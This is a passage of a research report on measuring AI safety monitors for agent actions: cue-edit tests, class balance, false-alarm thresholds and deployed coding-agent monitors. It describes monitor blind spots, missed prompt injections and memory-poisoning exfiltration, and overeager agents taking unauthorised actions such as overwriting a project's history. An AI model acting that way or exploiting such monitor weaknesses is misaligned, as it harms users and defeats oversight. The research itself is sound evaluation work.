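| Do the monitor's decisions go with the cue? | Compare flag rates with and without the cue, among examples with the same label | This cue is worth testing on this monitor |
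| Does changing only the cue change the decision? | Run the monitor on original and edited versions | This monitor is sensitive to this edit |

The crude rules based on command length and tool names answer only the first question. The flag rates on tagged and untagged AgentDojo steps answer the second, but the steps differ in more than the tag. Isolating the cue's effect requires editing the cue itself, and a changed decision is a mistake only if the edit preserved the correct label and all the evidence for it.

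*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows why a cue's correlation with the label doesn't establish whether changing the cue would change the label. If restaurant reviewers tend to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't make the review negative. Conversely, in the invented example with two vendors, neither the request nor the payment call predicts the label by itself, but changing either one changes the label. Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject.

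For a monitor that always gives the same answer to the same input, the result of an edit is the flip rate, the share of examples on which the decision changes:

flip rate = (1/n) × [number of examples with g(xᵢ′) ≠ g(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the original example, xᵢ′ the edited one, and g the monitor's decision, with 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. Many monitors don't always give the same answer, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger use the average change in the probability of a flag:

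Δ = (1/n) × Σ {Pr[g(xᵢ′) = 1] − Pr[g(xᵢ) = 1]}

The flip rate counts changes in both directions, whereas in Δ an increase in one step's chance of being flagged can cancel a decrease in another's.

### Sixty-four steps in five versions

Demirkiran and Ernstberger took eight safe and eight unsafe steps from each of AgentDojo-Traj's four domains. All 64 steps had the INFORMATION tag in their history. They chose the steps by applying a fixed formula to each step's identifier before running any monitor on the edited versions, so the monitors' results on the edits could not influence the selection.

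The monitors read each step in five versions:

- The original.
- A version with the tag renamed to UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT and the text inside it unchanged.
- A version with opaque tool names, each made of "tool_" and 12 meaningless characters. The new name replaced the old one everywhere in the step, and the tool's description and arguments stayed.
- A version with both edits.
- A formatting placebo, which changed only the white space in the data format around the step.

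Of the seven monitors they had compared, they chose Claude Haiku 4.5 because its flags were most strongly associated with the tag. They called it three times on each version of each step, for a total of 960 calls. After seeing Haiku's results, they repeated the whole procedure with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Both models had to state whether the user's request was malicious, whether an attack had caused the action to depart from the request, and how harmful the action was. Each "yes" to the first two questions added 0.4 to a score, the harm rating added up to 0.2, and a total of 0.5 or more counted as a flag. A very harmful action with no malicious request and no attack, such as an overeager agent's unauthorised payment, would therefore score at most 0.2 and pass. AgentDojo's users make innocent requests, so a flag normally required the model to report an attack, and the tag is evidence about whether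 there was one.

### Repeats and a placebo

The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes why identical inputs often still give different answers. A server processes requests in batches, and batch size can change the order of the arithmetic. This produces tiny numerical differences, which can change the model's choice when two words are almost equally probable.

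If a monitor flags a step with probability p, two identical calls give different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). For a step that it flags half the time, a researcher who ran the original and an edited version once each would see the verdict change half the time, even if the edit had no effect.

Repeating identical inputs shows how often a monitor changes its verdict by chance, and this noise can be subtracted from the flip rate. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, which tested whether rewording a safety policy changes a monitor's verdicts on ASSEBench and R-Judge episodes. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a rewording, but it also changed 6.8% of them on identical repeats. The difference, averaged over rewordings that kept the policy's meaning, was a statistically insignificant 1.1 percentage points. Without the repeats,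 GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable of the four small models tested.

Subtraction can also hide a real effect. Suppose an edit raises the probability of a flag on a step from p to q. The expected flip rate between one original and one edited call is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and subtracting the disagreement between two original calls leaves

(q − p)(1 − 2p)

If p is 0.5, this is zero for any q, so an edit that raised the probability of a flag from 0.5 to 1 would appear to have no effect. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, had this problem in a pilot, where a wrong setting made a model so inconsistent that subtraction removed the entire effect of rewording. They still subtract, but don't interpret results from a model that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. Demirkiran and Ernstberger report self-disagreement separately and estimate Δ, which is 0.5 in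 the example above. They also shuffled the versions together so that a change in the provider's service partway through would not affect only the edited calls.

Running a monitor several times on the same input shows how much its output varies when nothing changes. A placebo, which is an edit that should not matter, shows how much the monitor reacts to irrelevant changes. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine, in which swapping the patient's gender in 919 exam questions changed 14.9% of a model's answers. Rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%, so there was little sign that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

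### Claude Haiku 4.5

Haiku flagged all 96 calls on unsafe steps in every version, so its results differ only in false alarms, according to Mou and colleagues' labels. The counts below and the last two accuracies are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | Safe calls flagged, of 96 | Change in flagging over all 64 steps, in points (95% range) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 | | 73.44% |
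| Tag renamed | 35 | −8.33 (−15.05 to −2.49) | 81.77% |
| Opaque tool names | 73 | +11.46 (2.69 to 20.59) | 61.98% |
| Both edits | 46 | −2.60 (−8.99 to 2.99) | 76.04% |
| Placebo | 48 | −1.56 (−6.78 to 2.78) | 75.00% |

The monitor's accuracy on the same 64 actions varied by almost 20 points depending on the names of the tag and the tools. Relative to the placebo rather than the original, renaming the tag lowered flagging by 6.77 points (range 1.61 to 12.82), and giving the tools opaque names raised it by 13.02 points (range 4.92 to 21.72).

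The new tag changed the number of Haiku's flags on only six of the 32 safe steps. Flags on those six fell by 16, out of a possible 18, so at least four steps went from three flags to none. Opaque names raised the number of flags on nine steps and lowered it on two.

The evidence is weaker than the ranges make it look, because so few steps changed. Compared with the placebo, the new tag lowered flagging in five of the source interactions and raised it in none. If the edit had no effect, five changes would all go the same way about one time in 16. The evidence for opaque names is a little stronger, since flagging rose in eight interactions and fell in one. Opaque names raised flagging in all four domains, while the new tag made no difference in banking.

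On its own, one edit removed 16 flags and the other added 22. If their effects simply added, the two together would have added about six flags, but they removed five. The difference could be chance, or Haiku may have relied more on the tag when the tool names were uninformative.

The mixture formula gives a rough estimate of how much the tag's name affects Haiku's false-alarm rate on the whole benchmark. Renaming the tag cut Haiku's false-alarm rate on the safe steps in the sample by 16.67 points. If it had the same effect on all tagged safe steps, which are 37% of the safe class, Haiku's overall false-alarm rate would fall from 27.8% to 21.6%, which would still be the highest of the seven monitors.

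### Luna's association and its paired result

Luna had flagged tagged safe steps more often than untagged ones, by 10.48 points (range 7.17 to 14.11). In the paired test, renaming the tag changed Luna's flagging rate by 0.00 points (−3.13 to 3.17), and using opaque tool names raised it by 1.04 points (−2.08 to 4.41). Luna flagged every unsafe step in every version, and no step went from three flags to none or from none to three.

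The paired test gives no sign that Luna was reacting to the word INFORMATION, though the association alone might have suggested it. The two figures are not quite on the same scale, because the association covers only safe steps. On safe steps alone, the paired range is about twice as wide, roughly −6 to 6 points, which still excludes an effect as large as 10.48.

Calling Luna only once on each version would have been misleading here too. Its decision changed on 6% to 7% of the steps between one call on the original and one on the edited version, but it changed just as often between identical calls.

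Luna may still respond to the tag's presence, because a renamed tag still marks the text as coming from outside. A monitor that responds to any such marking could have a large association without responding to the new name. Testing this would require removing or adding the tag. For Haiku, the tag's name accounts for perhaps a quarter at most of the 74.09-point association, and the experiment doesn't identify what accounts for the rest.

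### TS-Guard and the other monitors

Demirkiran and Ernstberger used the flip rate for TS-Guard because its decisions can be made fully repeatable. On a laptop, they ran a compressed copy that stores the model's numbers at lower precision. The copy matched the published model's decision on 63 of 64 original steps.

Renaming the tag changed three of TS-Guard's 64 decisions (4.7%, range 1.0% to 13.1%). Using opaque names changed three of 63, with one answer excluded because it ran too long, and making both edits changed six of 64. The crude tag-and-verb rule would have changed its decision on 42 steps when the tag was renamed, and only two of TS-Guard's three changes under that edit went in the direction the rule predicts, so TS-Guard was not following the rule.

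The sample is split equally across domains and labels, which understates TS-Guard's sensitivity. If the results were reweighted to match all 673 tagged steps in the dataset, its flip rate for the new tag would be about 9%. TS-Guard also wasn't tested with a placebo edit. It gives the same verdict on the same input, so it didn't need repeat runs, but it can still react to trivial changes. The three flips may be no more than any small edit would cause.

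GPT-5.5, tested with one call per version, changed its decision on one to three steps per edit. It also changed one decision between two runs on the unedited steps, so these results are weak evidence about whether the edits affected its decisions.

Models also differed in how often their verdicts changed when Weng and colleagues reworded the policy without changing its meaning. After they subtracted the rate at which each model disagreed with itself, the rewordings changed 7.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, 3.6% of Haiku's and none of the larger GPT-5.6 Sol's. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts.

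Stability under edits is not enough to recommend a monitor, since one that flagged everything would never change its verdict. Weng and colleagues therefore also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change some verdicts. The swap changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran a similar check on TS-Guard, using eight generated pairs that differed in what the user had authorised. TS-Guard scored the unsafe member higher in five pairs and tied on three, a rank accuracy of 0.81, though nobody had independently checked the labels.

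### What else the edits changed

Demirkiran and Ernstberger do not claim that Haiku was using a shortcut, because neither edit was clearly neutral. The new tag explicitly labels the text as untrusted and external, which "INFORMATION" does not. A monitor could reasonably treat text with that warning differently, for example by assuming that the agent had been warned too.

Replacing a tool name like "send_money" with "tool_" and 12 random characters removes evidence about what a call does, and the tool's description may not make up for the loss. In *Live API-Bench* (2025), which tests how well agents call tools, replacing the names of tools and arguments with uninformative ones lowered performance by only about 3% where the descriptions were rich. Where the tools were more generic and harder to describe, performance fell almost to zero. It may be sensible for a monitor to rate a call as more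 suspicious when it can't tell what the tool does.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that a model should not be expected to ignore changes to a feature that the correct label depends on. The label may depend on a tool's name, for example.

The form of a meaningless name can also matter. In *Lomekwi* (2026), a Claude Opus model explored an environment whose objects had disguised names. When the names were random strings like those Haiku saw, the model lost track of what it was holding and tried to use objects that did not exist. Invented words such as "skond" led it to imagine a fantasy game. Single letters worked best. Some of Haiku's extra flags could therefore come from difficulty following long random names through a step's history.

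The placebo was also very mild because it changed no words, while the other edits replaced words, many times in some steps. Yang and colleagues expect a model's answers to vary more when an edit changes more of the text, so their control rewordings change as much of the text as the main edit does. Haiku's effects might be smaller when measured against that kind of control.

No person checked that the edits preserved the correct labels while blind to which version was the original and which was edited. The sample was also small. Haiku missed none of the 32 unsafe steps, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9% on edited unsafe steps.

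### A cleaner edit

A better test of the tag would replace it with several equally vague words, such as "DETAILS" or "CONTENT", and average the results so that they did not depend on one word. A separate edit would test the association directly, which renaming cannot do, by putting the original tag around harmless tool output in some of the 547 untagged safe steps. The agent's action would not change and there would still be no attack, so any extra flags could only be a reaction to the tag.

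Tool names could be changed as in *EO-Gym* (2026), a test environment for agents that analyse satellite data. *EO-Gym* replaced only the first word of each tool's name with a synonym, so that "compute_vegetation_mask" became "derive_vegetation_mask". The new name is unfamiliar but contains the same information. A matching placebo could rename tools that the agent never called, as Jiao and Anderson did with their edited schemas, and change about the same amount of text.

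Weng and colleagues' procedure could provide the missing human check. Three annotators compared the original and reworded policies on six points, including scope and exceptions, and accepted a rewording only if all three agreed that none of the six had changed. They accepted 97% on the first attempt. For cue edits, the annotators would judge whether the action, its authorisation and its effect were the same, without knowing which version was the original.

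Using all 321 tagged safe steps instead of 32 would narrow Haiku's range for the new tag on safe steps from about ±12 points to about ±4. At the original run's prices, three calls on each of six versions would cost around $20. The test should also keep the unsafe steps, because an edit that removed false alarms by making the monitor miss attacks would not be an improvement.

Researchers could also apply the same cue edits to matched pairs of authorised and unauthorised episodes and keep the originals, giving four versions of each episode. A monitor would pass only if it flagged both unauthorised versions and neither authorised one. A monitor that flagged everything would fail, as would one that relied only on the cue.

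## Class balance, units of counting and false alarms in real use

Benchmark builders have to decide how many safe examples to include, as well as what those examples contain. Changing the number can raise or lower some scores, even if the monitor and the kinds of example stay the same.

### The score for flagging everything

A monitor that flags every example has a recall of 1. Its precision is p, the unsafe share of the benchmark, because that share of its flags is correct. Its F1 is therefore

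F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p/(1 + p)

In AgentHarm-Traj, 525 of the 731 steps are unsafe when controversial steps count as unsafe (p = .718), so a monitor that flags every step gets an F1 of .836. Mou and colleagues report an F1 of .848 for GPT-4o on the same steps. The two scores are close because GPT-4o flagged 666 of the steps.

For any monitor with recall r and false-alarm rate F,

F1 = 2pr / [p + pr + (1 − p)F]

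The invented monitor from the start of this report has a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Its balanced accuracy is 0.85 whatever the class sizes, but its F1 depends heavily on them.

| Unsafe share of the benchmark | F1, invented monitor | F1, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Flagging everything scores higher than a monitor once p exceeds (r − F)/(1 − F), which is 0.78 for this monitor. A benchmark builder could raise p above that threshold just by leaving out safe examples.

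A high share of unsafe steps also narrows the F1 differences between monitors. On AgentHarm-Traj, Llama Guard 3's F1 is only 1.5 points above GPT-4o's, but its balanced accuracy is .817, compared with .590 for GPT-4o. TS-Guard has the best F1 of the eight monitors, at .902, but a lower balanced accuracy than Llama Guard 3, at .754. TS-Guard misses fewer unsafe steps than Llama Guard 3 but raises far more false alarms. These false alarms lower its F1 only slightly because there are so few safe steps.

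A monitor can score a lower F1 than flagging everything would and still tell unsafe steps from safe ones. On ASB-Traj, flagging everything would score .653, and seven of the eight monitors score less than that. One of them, GPT-4o, has an F1 of .630, but it caught 60% of the unsafe steps and passed 71% of the safe ones, for a balanced accuracy of .66, which is well above chance. A second measure, such as balanced accuracy, is needed to show whether a monitor can distinguish safe steps from unsafe ones, because the baseline shows only the F1 it could get without doing so.

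### Six benchmarks with different class balances

*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard model that picks a safety policy from a library before judging an episode. The paper compares this model with 19 other monitors on six benchmarks, using F1 for the unsafe class. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's class sizes and scores.

| Benchmark | Unsafe | Safe | F1 for flagging everything | Monitors scoring higher, of 20 |
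|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 500 | 500 | 66.7 | 15 |
| R-Judge | 702 | 540 | 72.2 | 12 |
| ASSEBench | 806 | 670 | 70.6 | 11 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 189 | 100 | 79.1 | 0 |
| HINTBench | 583 | 126 | 90.2 | 11 |
| AgentHazard | 2,653 | 0 | 100.0 | 0 |

Some of these class sizes differ from the original releases. R-Judge, for example, was published with 569 records and has 1,242 here.

Jiang and colleagues rank monitors by their average F1 over the six benchmarks. RePolicy comes first with 88.2, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 84.2, GPT-5.4 with 83.1 and GLM-5.1 with 81.1. A monitor that flagged every example would average 79.8 and come fifth, just ahead of AgentDoG, the best of the other specialised guard models. If AgentHazard were excluded from the average, the same monitor would score 75.8 and come eleventh.

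AgentHazard contains harmful computer tasks, split into steps that can each look legitimate, and no safe episodes. Jiang and colleagues point out that such a benchmark cannot measure false alarms. Specificity, balanced accuracy and AUC are undefined, and precision is 1 for any monitor that flags anything. F1 then depends only on recall, r, and equals 2r/(1 + r), which is higher than r unless r is 0 or 1. RePolicy's F1 of 99.2% corresponds to a recall of 98.4%, and GPT-5.4's F1 of 87.1% to a recall of 77.2%. Recall is the only meaningful measure here, and it needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate from another set of episodes.

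HINTBench, which covers agents that go wrong without any attack, includes safe episodes, so balanced accuracy and AUC are usable. However, it has only 126 of them, so estimates of false-alarm rates are imprecise. If a monitor flagged half of them, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate would span about nine points in each direction. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a true rate above 2%. F1 is hard to interpret on this benchmark because flagging every episode scores 90.25. AgentDoG has the same score, which might be a coincidence or might mean that it flagged every episode.

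On OpenAgentSafety, which records agents using real browsers, shells and messaging platforms, all 20 monitors score below the baseline, and the highest F1 is RePolicy's 62.8. With 189 unsafe episodes and 100 safe ones, that score is compatible with any recall from 46%, with no false alarms, to 70%, with every safe episode flagged. A monitor at the low end of that range would be cautious but useful, while one at the high end would do worse than chance. The F1 shows only that RePolicy missed at least 30% of the unsafe episodes.

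The other three benchmarks are close to balanced and have at least 500 safe episodes each, so recall, specificity and balanced accuracy all have fairly small margins of error. On ATBench, plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy because the classes are the same size. On all six benchmarks, precision depends on the share of episodes that are unsafe, so it gives almost no information about what fraction of a monitor's alarms would be real in use.

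### Steps, interactions and episodes

Class balance also depends on whether the builder counts interactions or steps. AgentHarm-Traj has 72 harmful interactions and 125 benign ones. The harmful interactions contribute an average of 7.29 steps each and the benign ones 1.65, so most of the steps are unsafe although most of the interactions are safe.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger recalculated TS-Guard's scores in two other ways. One gives each interaction the same total weight, divided among its steps. The other counts a single verdict per interaction, the one TS-Guard gave on most of its steps.

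| Unit | Unsafe share | TS-Guard's F1 | F1 for flagging everything | TS-Guard's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 72% | .902 | .836 | .754 |
| Interaction, equal weight | 37% | .719 | .535 | .776 |
| Interaction, majority verdict | 37% | .714 | .535 | .770 |

TS-Guard's F1 falls by 18 points when each interaction counts equally, because the share of unsafe examples halves. The monitor does no worse, since the published accuracy and balanced accuracy imply that its recall stays at about 97% and its false-alarm rate drops slightly, from 46% to about 42%. Its F1 lead over flagging everything grows from 7 points to 18.

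The right unit depends on what the developer wants to measure. Steps are the unit for how often the monitor interrupts an agent, and interactions are the unit for how many users meet a false alarm. Counting interactions also requires a rule for combining the verdicts within each one. A majority verdict is unsuitable for a monitor that blocks calls, because a single blocked call interrupts the user.

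If a monitor raises an alarm on an episode whenever it flags any step, the false-alarm rate grows with the length of the episode. For n safe steps, each with a false-alarm rate F and independent of the others, the rate for the whole episode is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

At F = 0.4%, if steps were independent, an episode of 10 steps would have a 4% chance of at least one false alarm and an episode of 100 steps would have a 33% chance. In practice, a monitor that flags a command will probably flag it again when the agent repeats it, so false alarms cluster and fewer episodes have one. Even so, the false alarm rate per step can be much lower than the share of episodes in which a user sees a false alarm.

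### Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate

AUC avoids the problem of class balance, but it averages over every possible threshold. Developers mostly care about thresholds that few safe episodes exceed, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee good detection at those thresholds. Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured detection at such a threshold on the LinuxArena sample. They set each score's threshold so that 1% of 200 honest runs raised an alarm, then counted how many of 70 attacks exceeded it.

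| Score | AUC | Attacks detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 | .896, averaged within groups of similar command length | 30 of 70 (.429) |
| Character patterns in the commands | .934, on the larger set of 576 episodes | 18 of 70 (.257) |
| Average command length | .905 | 16 of 70 (.229) |

The AUCs come from different sets or calculations, so they are not directly comparable. But two rows with AUCs of about .9 have detection rates of 43% and 23%. Command length ranks most attacks above most honest runs, but some honest runs also have very short commands. A threshold strict enough to exclude those runs also excludes three quarters of the attacks.

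This comparison separates the model from the crude rules better than AUC does, but it is much noisier. One percent of 200 runs is two runs, so the threshold depends on the few honest runs with the highest scores, and a different sample could change it a lot. The difference between 18 and 16 attacks is negligible.

The Opus monitor's detection rate rises to .785 (95% interval .610 to .937) when actions are counted individually. The threshold allows alarms on 1% of the 12,494 actions in the honest runs, and an attack counts as detected if any of its actions exceeds it. This calculation also includes four attacks with no shell commands.

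A 1% false alarm rate allows very different numbers of alarms depending on whether it is measured over runs or actions. One percent of runs is two alarms in the whole honest set, while one percent of actions is about 125, or 0.6 per run. Honest runs average 62 actions, so if false alarms fell on actions independently, about 47% of honest runs would contain at least one. A reader who saw only ".785 at 1% false alarms" could easily assume that 99% of honest runs finish without a false alarm.

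The figure may also include alarms that came too late. LinuxArena's official measure counts only detections before the harm, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger could not reproduce that measure because the public sample doesn't record which step caused the harm.

### Thresholds set on easier examples

A developer who sets a threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate gets that rate only on safe examples like the ones used to set it. Suppose a monitor's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for ordinary tasks, 1 for harmless look-alikes and 3 for unsafe episodes. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of ordinary tasks, 9% of look-alikes and 75% of unsafe episodes. Raising it to 3.33 reduces the share of look-alikes flagged to 1%, but also reduces the share of unsafe episodes flagged to 37%.

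One laboratory could therefore report this monitor's recall at 1% false alarms as 75% and another as 37%, and both would be correct. Readers can't interpret either figure unless the laboratory also describes the safe examples it used to measure the false alarm rate.

Ordinary tasks can also cause many false alarms. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that plant instructions in an agent's stored memory to make it send data out. The detector checks the order of operations, such as recalling a memory before sending a message, but not who receives the message. Its first published false-alarm rate came from sessions in which an attacker had poisoned the memory but no data leaked. A follow-up study ran 13 models through 4,160 sessions with only legitimate memories, such as deadlines and meeting times, and asked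 the agent to email its team a status update. The detector flagged 41.2% of these sessions.

An agent that looks up a deadline and emails it to colleagues performs the same operations as one that looks up a secret and emails it to an attacker. In 200 further sessions, the agent never recalled a memory before sending. Adding these sessions lowered the overall false alarm rate to 39.3%, the rate expected if the detector flagged none of them. Normal work that uses the memory is therefore the hard case for this detector, and a safe class made only of failed attacks would not have shown this.

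### One unsafe episode in 10,000

Benchmarks usually contain at least as many unsafe episodes as safe ones, while developers hope that unsafe episodes are rare in use. Let π be the share of an agent's real episodes that are unsafe. The share of alarms that are real is

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)F]

Suppose a monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and an agent does something unsafe in one episode out of 10,000. A million episodes contain 100 unsafe ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe episodes. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are correct.

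| Unsafe share of episodes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% |

Better recall barely helps, because even if the monitor caught all 100 unsafe episodes, only 0.99% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one safe episode in 10,500. A benchmark with a few hundred safe episodes cannot establish a rate that low. Even if the monitor raised no false alarms, a developer would have to test it on about 31,500 safe episodes to be 95% confident that its rate was below 0.0095%.

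Whether about 105 false alarms for each real one is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. That many would be a heavy burden for a security team that reads every flagged episode, but they might not matter if an alarm only makes the agent try something else. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for a blocked call, and Anthropic says a false alarm usually leads to a single retry. The session stops for a human after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

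Nobody has published a reliable value of π for coding agents. The closest figures come from sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged for review in May and June 2026. Anthropic reports that a model regraded these sessions and marked 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of those in auto mode as containing a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Because the sessions were preselected, the share among all sessions is probably much lower, but calculating it requires knowing how many sessions the pipeline did not flag and what they contained.

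### Two deployed coding-agent monitors

Anthropic tested Claude Code's monitor on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The monitor has two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. The second reasons about the calls the filter flagged and can allow them.

| | Real calls flagged (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
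|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 810 of the filter's 850 alarms on real calls, but it raises the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. The 95% interval for the 17% is wide, roughly 9% to 30%, because there are only 52 overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it treated the request "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

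The 52 actions come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. This is a sensible way to find real cases, but only those that people noticed. If people and the monitor both overlook subtler actions, the monitor's true miss rate is above 17%.

Anthropic treats the 10,000 calls as benign and does not say how it checked them. The employees' work is also not a random sample of what Claude Code's customers do.

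OpenAI published a comparable evaluation of Auto-review, a monitor for its coding agent Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. Auto-review approves or denies its requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, ran the monitor on requests from March 2026 that OpenAI's own users had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them.

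They also give an effective approval rate of 99.93% over all of Codex's actions. The two rates have different denominators. In their illustration, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and never reach the monitor. Auto-review denies seven of the other 720, which is about 1% of the requests it reviews and 0.07% of all actions.

The first rate measures the monitor's judgement, and the second measures how often the whole system interrupts the agent. A developer could improve the second rate by enlarging the sandbox, without changing the monitor. Claude Code's 0.4% cannot be meaningfully compared with either figure, because the two products send different actions to their monitors and the two companies sampled different work.

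The unit of counting also matters in deployment, because a small block rate per call can affect a noticeable share of sessions. At Gusto, a software company that uses Claude Code's auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one blocked call, according to Anthropic. A rate of 0.4% per call would produce that figure in sessions of about 26 calls if blocks were independent. Some of Gusto's blocks were presumably correct, so 10% is not a false-alarm rate.

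To measure recall, Trębacz and colleagues used mostly synthetic cases, because real internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of the synthetic prompt injections in three attack categories. Across all injection categories, including destructive deletion, it denied 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the additional actions it missed too minor to deny. Like Anthropic's evaluation, this one measures false alarms on real work but takes most of its unsafe examples from other sources. Any difference in style between the two sources could help the monitor, as it does in a benchmark whose safe and unsafe examples have separate origins.

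### User approval as a safe label

Trębacz and colleagues apply a clear rule, labelling a request safe if the user approved it. Approval can settle whether an action was authorised, but it is weak evidence that anyone considered the consequences. Trębacz and colleagues themselves mention users who approve commands without understanding them, because of fatigue or lack of expertise.

Anthropic measured how weak human review of permission prompts can be. Claude Code's users approve 97% of these prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

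Suppose users approve 97% of prompts overall and 86.4% of dangerous ones, and a builder keeps only the approved actions. The share of dangerous actions would then be 0.864/0.97, or 89%, of what it was before filtering, a reduction of only about a tenth. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they may have been less careful than OpenAI's engineers. But the experiment gives good reason not to treat an approved action as safe without checking it.

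Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its monitor does better than manual approval, which is a reason for caution about that comparison. There is less reason for caution about the finding that people approve most prompts, which fits the complaints of fatigue from both companies.

### SWE-BENIGN

Researchers outside the laboratories can use *SWE-BENIGN* (2026), a restricted-access set of 4,000 real tool calls by Claude Code, built to measure false alarms. The calls come from *SWE-chat*, whose current version has almost 18,000 coding sessions. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected the sessions from public code repositories whose developers had chosen to log them. They describe these developers as early adopters who may not represent other users.

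*SWE-BENIGN* includes only calls made in a mode where Claude Code asks for no permission, because a monitor would be the only safeguard there. The builders drew the calls at random from 95,748 eligible ones. This avoids selecting calls for looking dull or suspicious, which makes many safe classes too easy or too hard.

The block rate also depends on which calls are counted. Claude Code's own rules allow 1,890 of the 4,000 calls automatically, including every file read, so only 2,110 would reach its monitor. A monitor that blocked 48 calls would have a block rate of 1.2% over the whole set and 2.3% over the calls it judged. The builders also dropped calls with extremely long histories so that every monitor could read every example. In the source data, a monitor had blocked 2.2% of the dropped calls and 1.2% of the rest. Dropping them changes the overall rate little, because they made up only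 about 2% of calls, but it removes some of the cases most likely to cause false alarms.

Real data can contain surface cues too. Before releasing SWE-chat, its publishers replaced passwords and keys with markers such as "REDACTED", and 58% of the calls in *SWE-BENIGN* have such a marker somewhere in their history. *SWE-BENIGN*'s builders have seen monitors reason about these markers. A false alarm caused by a marker would not occur on the original session, so the builders recommend reporting results separately for calls with and without markers.

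The set's 4,000 calls also come from only 61 users, and in the pool the builders drew from, ten users account for 67% of the calls. A confidence interval that treated the calls as independent would therefore be too narrow. The dataset's documentation warns against quoting one pooled block rate as a monitor's false-alarm rate. It recommends using the set to compare monitors on identical calls and to study what triggers them.

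### Unsafe episodes in unlabelled traffic

The name *SWE-BENIGN* reflects an assumption that the data is benign, since the dataset's harm-label field reads "unlabelled" in every row. The source collection has no harm labels either, because Baumann and colleagues had models annotate sessions for success, type of user, purpose of each request and objections by the user, but not for unsafe actions.

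None of those annotations can serve as a safety label. Users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns, which is too often for an objection to signal danger. A successful session can also contain harm. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the committed code. It found about 3.8 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything as in code that people wrote. Some of these sessions would be unsafe under a policy that covers omissions, such as the missing session check that Feng and colleagues describe.

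If a share π of the unlabelled traffic is unsafe, the share of it that a monitor flags is

flag rate = πr + (1 − π)F

A builder who assumes that all traffic is benign reports the flag rate as the false-alarm rate. The error is negligible for a monitor that raises many false alarms but can be large for one that raises few. For example, if 0.2% of calls are unsafe and the monitor catches 83% of them, a flag rate of 0.4% includes 0.17 percentage points of correct alarms, and the true false-alarm rate is about 0.23%.

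The assumption also makes monitors look worse for catching unsafe calls. Suppose two monitors both have a true false-alarm rate of 0.2% on this traffic, but one catches 90% of the unsafe calls and the other catches 30%. Their flag rates would be 0.38% and 0.26%, so the worse monitor would appear to raise about a third fewer false alarms. Unsafe calls that neither monitor flags would count as correct passes.

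Reviewing the flagged calls fixes most of this with little work. In Anthropic's test, both stages together flagged about 40 of the 10,000 calls. A few people who had not seen the monitor's reasoning could label those 40 under a written policy in about a day. The false-alarm rate would be the number of flags they judged wrong divided by roughly 10,000. To compare several monitors, the reviewers would label every call that at least one monitor flagged.

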